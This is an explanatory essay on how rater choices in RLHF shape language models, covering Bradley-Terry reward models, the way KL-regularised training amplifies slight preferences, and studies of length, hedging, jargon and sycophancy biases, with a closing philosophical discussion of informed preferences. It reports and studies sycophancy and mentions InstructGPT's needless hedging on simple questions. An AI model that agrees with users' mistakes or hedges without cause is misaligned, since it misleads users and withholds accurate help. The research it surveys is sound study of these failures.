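# Which rater preferences an AI model should match and which it should override

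## How raters' choices shape a model

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, because on the web a question is often followed by another question, a joke or a wrong answer. Developers therefore train the model further. For part of that training, they show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model to write more answers like the ones people pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

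Raters sometimes prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right, such as that it sounds confident, looks thorough because it is long, or agrees with what they already thought. A model trained to match their choices faithfully picks up these qualities along with the good ones. But if the developer overrides those choices, people get answers they like less, and the developer can be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent.

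### One comparison, from prompt to trained assistant

Suppose someone asks a model why their basil has yellow leaves, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is "You are overwatering it. Let the soil dry out." Answer B is "Overwatering is the most likely cause, though a nitrogen shortage looks much the same. Is the soil wet an inch down?" A rater (a person who chooses between answers or scores them to help train or test a model) picks A. That choice is a pairwise comparison. Preference data consists of many thousands of these comparisons, each recorded with its prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer.

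Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to collect raters' preferences. Some raters use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use an eight-point scale with no tie, so they have to favor one answer. Users of a finished product may see only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under a single answer. Before training, developers usually reduce a graded comparison to "chosen" and "rejected", so a rater who barely prefers A counts the same as one who finds B useless. The chosen answer is only the better of the two in the rater's judgment, and both could be wrong. Developers accept these limits because most people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves.

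The next step turns the clicks into numbers. A reward model is a second model, trained on preference data to predict which answer raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, the reward. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

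Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. Training starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them, pair by pair, to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model puts A ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B.

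A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against treating it as an absolute measure.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the whole sequence to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs to compare. The reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The assistant wrote an answer to each prompt,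 the reward model scored it without any rater reading it, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as.

The method worked well enough to become standard. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have since found shortcuts such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the assistant directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, but relies on the same formula.

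### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each answer has one score, which is the same for every rater and doesn't change over time. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, a single score can only express transitive preferences: if raters tend to choose A over B and B over C, they must tend to choose A over C. Such scores can't reproduce circular preferences, which a real rater could easily have. For example, a rater might choose a blunt answer over a careful one for its clarity, the careful one over a long one for its honesty, and the long one over the blunt one for its detail.

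In *Lecture 8* of his course on the method, Lambert thinks that essentially none of these conditions hold. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

The formula treats disagreement between raters similarly. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers had been equally close, about 84 labelers in 100 would have chosen the favourite and 16 the other answer. The formula treats the 16 as noise, as if the same people might choose differently tomorrow, and some of them might. But if experienced gardeners reliably want to hear about nitrogen and beginners reliably do not, one score per answer hides the split, and an assistant that maximises the score gives both groups the majority's answer. Ouyang and colleagues could not easily have distinguished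 noise from a lasting split, because most of their comparisons had only one labeler, to limit costs.

The formula also leaves out why a rater made a choice, so the score reflects good and bad reasons alike.

### Confidence, length and agreement

The rater who chose "You are overwatering it" may have known about basil, or may have just thought that answer sounded knowledgeable and the other, which said "likeliest" and asked a question, sounded like a guess. Nobody in this exchange has seen the soil, so the careful answer is more accurate, but a rater who prefers confidence would mark it down.

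A preference for length would show up in a different pair of answers. One reads, "Probably too much water. Let the top inch of soil dry before you water again." The other reads, "Basil is a popular herb that thrives in warm conditions, and yellow leaves can have a number of causes. One common cause is overwatering. To address this, consider letting the top inch of soil dry before you water again, and continue to monitor your plant." The second answer gives the same advice in about three times as many words, and a rater in a hurry may think it shows more knowledge because it is longer.

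Answers can differ in whether they agree with the user. A user asking about a basil plant with yellow leaves might add, "I think it needs more water." One answer agrees, "Good instinct! Yellow leaves can be a sign of thirst, so give it a proper soak." The other objects, "More water could make it worse. Yellow leaves on basil often mean that the roots are too wet." Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or praises a user and the facts do not warrant it.

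In all of these pairs the rater relies on a cue, a visible feature of an answer that readers use to guess at a less visible quality. Cues are often reliable, since people who know a subject tend to speak firmly about it, thorough answers run longer, and users are frequently right about their own plants. But a rater can follow a cue sensibly, given the information they have, and still pick the worse answer. The assistant may then rely on the cue more than the rater did, because training for a high score can turn a slight tendency in the raters' choices into a habit.

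### Whose choices, and for whom

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues hired mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia and asked them to infer from the text of each prompt what its writer had wanted. The labelers could not see how the answer would be used, so their guess may differ from what the user, who lives with the result, wanted.

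Users also act as raters when they click a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update trained partly on a new signal built from these clicks. Users know their own situation far better than a contractor does, but they also have a greater stake in being told they were right. For this reason, Lambert's textbook lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Users also click before they know how the advice turned out, such as whether a plant they asked about recovered or died. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve the same users' long-term interests.

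The developer also shapes the model by picking the raters, writing their instructions and settling their hard cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were training InstructGPT towards their own preferences as well as the labelers'. A business that builds a product on the model adds its own aims, which might include, in their example, getting people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

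Third parties don't rate a model's answers, even when those answers affect them. If a user asks for help with a furious letter to a neighbour, both the user and the rater may like the result, but the neighbour is the one who receives it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should weigh and people whose interests it should weigh. The first group includes Anthropic, the businesses that use the model, and users. The second includes the other party in a negotiation, towards whom Claude should be honest and considerate without taking their side. According to the document, Claude should also consider both what the user wants right now and their long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic.

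### Matching and overriding

Matching a rater's preference means giving the answer the rater would choose. Overriding it means giving an answer the rater would rank lower, on the ground that the answer is better. Both terms also cover training a model to give such answers. An unpopular answer that results from a factual error does not count as an override.

It matters whose preference a model overrides. An answer that overrides a contractor's preference may be just what the user wanted, and one that matches the user's preference may go against the developer's instructions.

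Developers can override raters' preferences at several points between a rater's choice and the model's reply. In the data, they can discard some comparisons or tell raters what to reward. Such an override can go too far. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one does not know, and later suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

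A developer can also counter raters' preferences through the reward, by subtracting from the score for length or by combining the score with others. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, whether they fit its written rules and whether users like them, and that the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. When users prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one, giving more weight to correctness overrides that preference.

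Written rules can also shape a model, and they do so openly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's published specification, which mixes hard rules with defaults that users can change. The model may adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. Under such a rule, a user's evident taste for breezy replies could make advice about basil breezier, but it should not change "probably" to "certainly".

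An assistant can also override a user's preference in a single reply by warning that more water may harm their plant, even though the user would have rated "good instinct!" higher. A reply can override one preference and follow another. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude has reason to think unwise, Askell and colleagues want it to voice the concern and then make the fix the user's way.

### Human choices as one input among several

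Models are now trained on automatic judgments as well as human raters' choices. A language-model judge is a language model told to compare or grade answers in place of a human rater. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of automatic rater, a reward model, which scores a single answer, and a judge, which picks the better of two. Anthropic has Claude rank possible responses using the constitution, and can use those rankings to train later versions. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often replace the rater by marking the correct solution as chosen and the faulty one as rejected.

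The balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is not public, and Lambert calls it unknown. Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central role. It can also influence a model indirectly, since an AI judge is usually an assistant that was itself trained on human choices.

How to settle a disagreement between a model and a rater about which answer is better depends on what can be checked. A checker can verify a sum, so nobody objects to overriding a rater who preferred the wrong total. The basil question also has a factual answer, but neither the rater nor the model can feel the soil to find it. For how long an answer should be, or how gently it should tell users they are wrong, there may be nothing to check except what some person prefers, now or on reflection.

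## Whether the tendency is the rater's or the reward model's

Before asking whether a model should override a rater preference, it helps to check that raters have that preference. A tendency can grow when the reward model learns from raters' choices, and again when the assistant learns from the reward model. If raters lean slightly towards confident answers and the assistant ends up sounding certain of everything, a developer who tones it down may be correcting the reward model without overriding any rater.

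### From a slight preference to a habit

With its penalty on drift from the starting model, the last stage of training looks for the probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β (beta) sets how much drift costs. The best trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / constant

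The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one, so it drops out of a comparison between two answers:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose raters pick the confident version of an answer 55% of the time, all else equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident version by exp(2.0), about 7.4. If the starting model wrote each version half the time, the trained assistant writes the confident one 88% of the time.

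Dividing the gap by β amounts to raising the raters' odds to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power here. The same training would turn a 70% preference into odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. If β were 1 and the assistant started at even odds, it would reproduce the raters' 55%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the assistant's shares match the raters' only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does. With no penalty on drift, the assistant always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if the majority is only 51%. Both results hold even if the reward model captures raters' choices perfectly. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from the open model Llama-2-7B, the starting model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability. The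 example's even start is therefore optimistic, and the starting model's own habits can affect the assistant's answers more than the raters' preferences do.

This amplification may not wrong the raters. An assistant that is always confident gives 55% of them the answer they would choose, while one that mixes the two versions 55 to 45 does so for only 50.5%. The other 45% lose out, as minorities do under any majority rule. However, raters judge one pair at a time, and a slight preference within a pair is weak evidence about whether they want every answer to sound certain.

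The case for correction is clearer when the reward model has the gap wrong, because fixing the error brings the assistant closer to what raters would choose. If the model learns a gap of 0.4 where raters' choices support 0.2, the same training multiplies the odds by about 55 instead of 7.4. An inflated gap can also reverse a ranking. If raters give confidence a weight of 0.2 and correctness 0.3, they will tend to choose a correct hedged answer over a wrong confident one, but a reward model that doubles the weight on confidence will score the wrong answer higher.

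The formula describes where training is heading, but real training may stop well short of that point. The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with β = 0.02 against a reward model known to give hedged answers lower scores. After 600 steps, the Llama model's stated confidence was still at its starting level.

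### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value means strong pressure towards reward.) Let s be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's mistake. Let W be the average of exp(reward/β), taken over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers, or all of them. Then

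change in share = s × (1 − s) × (W_agreeing − W_correcting) / W_all

With the numbers from the confidence example, this gives 0.25 × 6.4 / 4.2 = 0.38, the same rise from 50% to 88%.

The formula sets two conditions. First, the starting model must sometimes agree with the user and sometimes correct them, since s × (1 − s) is close to zero when it nearly always corrects. From a 1% start, the same reward gap raises agreement only to about 7%. Second, agreeing answers must have the higher average weight, and whether they do depends on how strong the training is. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing, and raters compare each with the same correction. They choose nine of them over the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is dangerous and they choose it only 10% of the time. The reward gaps are +0.20 for each of the nine and −2.20 for the tenth, for an average of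 −0.04. Under light training only this average matters, so agreement falls slightly, even though raters favoured nine of the ten agreeing answers over the correction. At β = 0.1 the dangerous answer almost disappears, the other nine gain weight, and agreement rises from 50% to 87%.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that, under light training, raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction determine the direction of the change. This holds exactly if the Bradley-Terry formula can fit the raters' choices. If it can't, the proof requires the raters' average preference to be larger than the reward model's errors. For example, if choice probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the proof covers a 55% preference only if the reward model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

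To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing from a larger batch led to more sycophancy, and on the rest it led to less.

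They conclude that sycophancy comes from raters' preferences and not from a failure of reward modelling. If so, correcting the reward model does override the raters. But their theory assumes the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, which largely rules out errors in the model itself. In the experiment, no human raters judged the 128 answers, so the tilt on a third of the prompts could have come from the raters behind the training data or from errors the reward model made in learning their preferences. They conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistaken belief will also mark down an answer that corrects it. Testing this would help to separate the two explanations.

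### People and reward models on the same pairs

A more direct test is to show people and reward models the same answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, and the two rewrites formed a pair. Each feature had 100 pairs with three human judgements per pair, and the majority counted as the human choice. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the same pairs.

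The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, they tended to choose answers with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to avoid them (−0.12). People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of the length pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. A developer could therefore bring these reward models down to the human rate without going against a majority of raters.

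For list formatting, by contrast, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. The two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs. Training an assistant to avoid lists on questions like these therefore overrides the raters' preference.

For sycophancy, the type of automatic rater matters. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time, so a developer who trains an assistant on their judgments could make it much more agreeable than the human raters wanted. Although the reward models' overall rate was close to people's, they often chose the agreeable answer on different pairs. They disagreed with the majority of people on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, while choosing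 at random would have produced 50% disagreement.

The human data in this comparison are limited. With 100 pairs, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The raters also disagreed often. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three chose the same answer on only about one length pair in six. This disagreement may have inflated the 39.4%. If 60% of all possible raters would choose a given answer, a majority of three will go the other way 35% of the time, so even a reward model that always predicted the wider majority would seem to conflict with people on about a third of such pairs. The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% is better evidence, because random error in the human majorities would pull the human figure towards 50%. The vagueness result needs more caution, because the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

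The rewrites are also artificial. When two answers differ in one exaggerated feature, people notice it, and they may dislike padding more when it is obvious. In ordinary answers, extra length often adds information. The experiment shows that these reward models favor some features more than people do when each is varied alone, but not how often this changes which of two natural answers is preferred.

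### Where the extra tendency comes from

The reward models' training data suggest one explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet when the rewrites varied only the jargon, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Perhaps the annotators preferred answers by people who knew the subject, and those answers happened to contain technical terms. Because the data don't record the annotators' reasons, the reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves.

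Reward models also have leanings from before any rater is involved, because developers usually build them from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across a wider set of prompts, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with the data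 held fixed. The experiment tested single words, not confidence or flattery, but it shows that the same human choices can produce reward models with different preferences.

Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily remove the preference for sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Human feedback may still have influenced the choices by shaping Gemma earlier.

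### Hedges, long answers and mistaken users

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tendencies in four strong, recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. Most of its questions had checkable answers, so the researchers could see when a surface feature made a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

The hedging test added a fixed phrase expressing doubt to the start of an answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, which is the opposite of what good calibration requires.

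To test the effect of length, the researchers used school maths problems. Each had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct one of about 170, and a correct one that a model had padded to nearly 480. To test sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The table gives Fein and colleagues' results.

| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is short | Picks the correct answer when it is long | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
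|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model did better than chance only when the correct answer was long. The four newer models learned from data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they now penalise correct answers for being long. This is the opposite of the tendency the developers set out to remove, so it probably didn't come from raters. But raters who can't check the maths might also choose a short wrong answer, and the study didn't include any human raters to test this.

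The same gap affects the hedging result. Raters may dislike hedges too, and the study doesn't show how much of the 22.6 points comes from their dislike and how much from the reward models exaggerating it. The study also used only one stock phrase, "I'm not entirely sure." Before a bare answer to a sum, that phrase reads more oddly than a doubt about a particular step, and raters might treat the two very differently.

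### How far to correct

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple fix. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately over long and short answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing length. They then removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. This raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct long answer from 56.2% to 75.5%. A similar fix for hedging brought every model's penalty to within four points of zero. Both fixes lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models by less than a point.

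The method did not work for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs. Users are often right, so agreement is some evidence of quality, and the two overlapped in the reward model's activations.

A fix that works can still go further than raters would want. The hedging fix aims to remove the penalty on hedges entirely, whatever raters think of them. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward to keep agreement with users' mistakes at the starting model's rate. If raters chose agreement 55% of the time, β were 0.1 and the starting model agreed half the time, this would mean subtracting the full 0.20. The assistant would then agree 50% of the time, despite the raters' slight preference for agreement. Subtracting 0.18 would leave it at 55%. Holding agreement at 50%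 may well be right when the user is wrong, but it overrides the raters' preference and needs a separate justification.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. The reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and retraining lowered that rate further. Their conflict with people on sycophancy rose by about four points, though with so few pairs the true change could be anything from an 11-point fall to a 19-point rise. Language-model judges have much more room for correction, since they choose the sycophantic answer around 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

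Corrections can also have side effects that no rater chose. In a further run of their experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted reward for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and the reward model scores unhedged answers well. The researchers advise developers to check the assistant's own answers for confidence and sycophancy, as well as length, after a correction. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without another taking its place.

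## What a preference expresses and whether it would survive better information

Suppose a developer has ruled out the reward model as the source of a bias towards longer answers, and the raters themselves tend to prefer them. Whether to follow that preference still depends on the reason for it, which the raters' recorded choices don't include.

Suppose a user asks how far away the Moon is, and a rater compares two answers. The first is "About 384,000 kilometres on average." The second is a paragraph about the mirrors that Apollo astronauts left on the surface and the lasers that scientists bounce off them. The rater prefers the second answer, which swaps two digits and gives the average distance as 348,000 kilometres.

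### Wants, judgements and cues

The rater may have enjoyed reading about the mirrors. The choice then expresses a want, like a taste for short answers or jokes, and the wrong figure does not make the enjoyment a mistake. Another rater might pick the paragraph because they half remember 348,000 as the right number. This choice expresses a judgement, a belief about the answer that can be true or false, and here it is false. A third rater might have no idea how far away the Moon is and rely on a cue, reasoning that anyone who knows about lasers and mirrors will have got the distance right.

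Relying on a cue is listed separately from misremembering a fact, though both end in a judgement, because the two errors need different corrections. A rater who misremembers the distance needs only the right number, but one who trusts detail will keep making mistakes until they learn how often detailed answers are wrong. Cues probably also matter more in training. Raters misremember different things, so many of their factual errors should cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if most raters trust detail in the same way, the reward model learns to score detailed answers higher.

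*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. A rater's click is direct evidence only of the disposition to choose. The paper calls preference a "thin" concept because a preference ranks options without giving the reasons, and it argues that without the reasons we are unlikely to predict which new options a person would endorse. For example, the rater who loved the mirrors would like more stories, while the rater who trusted the detail would like the right number.

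The difference also matters when a contractor rates answers for someone else. The user may not share the contractor's interest in space history, but if the contractor is right that 384,000 is correct, that judgement is useful to any user.

### When one choice mixes them

Many choices reflect both a want and a response to a cue. For example, a reader may enjoy confident prose and also believe it more because it sounds confident. A developer who tones the prose down removes something the reader likes, but the reader may be misled if it stays as it is.

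In principle, an experiment can separate raters' beliefs about accuracy from their other reasons for preferring an answer. Suppose 73% of raters choose the confident version of an answer, which implies a reward gap of 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. A similar group is then told, truthfully, that the two versions are equally likely to be right, and 62% choose the confident version, which implies a gap of 0.5. On these invented figures, half the gap came from what raters believed about accuracy and half from something the information did not change, perhaps a liking for the style. These figures describe only the group as a whole. Every rater may have had both motives, or about one in ten may have relied entirely on confidence as a sign of accuracy while the rest never thought about accuracy.

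Some preferences depend on beliefs. One reader may enjoy confident prose because it makes them feel they have understood the subject, and the enjoyment may fade if a short quiz shows that they haven't. Another reader may just like the sound of certainty, and would still like it after failing the quiz. Both would say they prefer confident answers, but only the second reader's preference survives better information.

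### Why informed preferences might carry the authority

Several philosophers and economists have argued that a preference has authority only if it would survive better information. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind.

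Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser, who is a fully informed version of the person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. For Railton, Lonnie's good is what this better-informed self would want him to want in his actual situation. The adviser's own needs don't count, since he may not be thirsty.

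If utilitarianism counts every satisfied preference, it must count a sadist's pleasure alongside a starving person's meal. Many critics respond by appealing to individual rights, but in *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) thinks we should first see whether we can clean, or launder, the preferences. The sadist example shows that laundering can mean removing malice as well as error. A user who wants a letter to a neighbour to be as wounding as possible may have every fact right. A developer who refuses to train a model to be cruel needs a reason that concerns the neighbour, and cannot claim to be giving the user what they would want if better informed.

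For error, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person's preferences matter because they show what would serve the things that person cares about.
2. A preference that rests on a false belief or a faulty inference can point away from those things.
3. What the person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error is a better guide to them.
4. So where the actual and the informed preference differ, a developer should follow the informed one.

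The second premise is hard to deny. The rater who trusted the detail wanted the right distance and chose the wrong one. Defenders of deference can reject the first premise by holding that people are entitled to decide for themselves even when they decide badly, including when they are only mistaken about the means to their own ends. Philosophers and economists have directed most of their criticism at the third premise. They doubt that there is always one thing the informed person would prefer, or that this preference would represent the actual person.

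### Telling the rater the missing fact

Developers could test this by telling the rater the missing fact and seeing whether the choice changes. If the rater switches to the shorter answer, 384,000, after learning the true distance, training for that answer overrides their first choice but matches their informed preference. If they still prefer the paragraph because it mentions the mirrors, they want the story, and the developer could offer it with the right number.

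In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) defends the economist Douglas Bernheim's stricter rule for calling a choice a mistake. The person must have misdescribed the options in a way that conflicts with information they already had, and they must have chosen differently from how they would have without the misdescription. A rater who misread the paragraph as citing NASA, but would have picked it anyway for the mirrors, does not meet the second condition. The first condition is narrower than the test because it excludes a rater who had no way of knowing the distance. That rater's choice is uninformed, and the case for correcting it rests on what they would choose once they knew.

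Raters can reason from a fact such as "the average distance is 384,000 kilometres", but if they are told that "astronomers prefer the first answer", they may switch out of deference, which would show little about what they want. They may also switch to please the experimenter. To check for this, the experimenter can give a comparison group a true but irrelevant fact, such as the Moon's diameter, and count only the extra switching among raters who were given the relevant fact.

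The test works best when people lack a single fact that somebody else knows. It is harder to apply to how blunt an assistant should be, because the missing facts include what it is like to use a blunt assistant for a year, which an experimenter can't convey in a sentence. Asking people again later supplies some of those facts, though hindsight has its own distortions.

### Doubts about the fully informed self

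David Sobel argued in 1994 that one mind may be unable to hold full information. To compare two lives fairly, a person may need to know each from the inside, and the experience of some lives depends on not knowing the alternatives. Someone raised in a closed religious community experiences it differently from a visitor who remembers city life. If the informed self lives through the options one after another, memories of the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it is left with conflicting evaluations that may not yield a single verdict.

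Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What people can appreciate depends partly on their character, so a self that fully appreciated every option might have to be a very different person. The actual person can then reasonably ask why they should follow that other person's wishes. Sobel similarly worried that Railton's adviser, knowing everything, might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after a serious brain injury, and might not want us to go on living it.

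In Thoma's simpler case, she might have no wish to read or learn if she knew all publicly available information, but we couldn't infer from this how much reading would benefit her now. The point applies quite strongly to an assistant, because a fully informed user would have no need to ask it anything. Railton's adviser avoids this difficulty because he considers what the actual, uninformed user should receive. But he must then know how much this user wants to learn rather than simply be told, and he can't determine that from extra facts about the Moon.

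Thoma's remedy is to limit how far the imagined self may depart from the real one. It adds information but leaves the person's current basic concerns unchanged. Adding one missing fact about the Moon stays well within that limit, which is a reason to prefer the test to the grander theories. Sobel's and Rosati's objections still largely apply to preferences about bluntness, encouragement or the right amount of detail. A year with a blunt assistant might change what the user cares about, and the earlier and later selves could both claim to speak for the user.

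### The rational agent inside

Economists call the attempt to recover a person's error-free preferences "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to identify the agent's preferences by removing the shell's effects. Infante and his colleagues see no evidence that such an agent exists.

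Their argument starts from choices that vary with something irrelevant. In one experiment they describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The students and workers seem inconsistent, but an economist can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high, or whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

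Infante and colleagues then imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But without a rule for trading health against pleasure, he may be unable to determine by reasoning which to choose. He still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and taking it violates no principle of reasoning. Even perfect reasoning may therefore fail to reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit, because Joe may not have one.

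Raters may be in Joe's position. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. If a rater picks detailed answers in the morning and short ones at the end of a shift, fatigue explains the difference, but it doesn't show which answers the rater "really" prefers. The tired rater might be a better stand-in for the typical user. The order of the two answers on the screen is the closest parallel to the cafeteria counter, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias towards either the first or the second.

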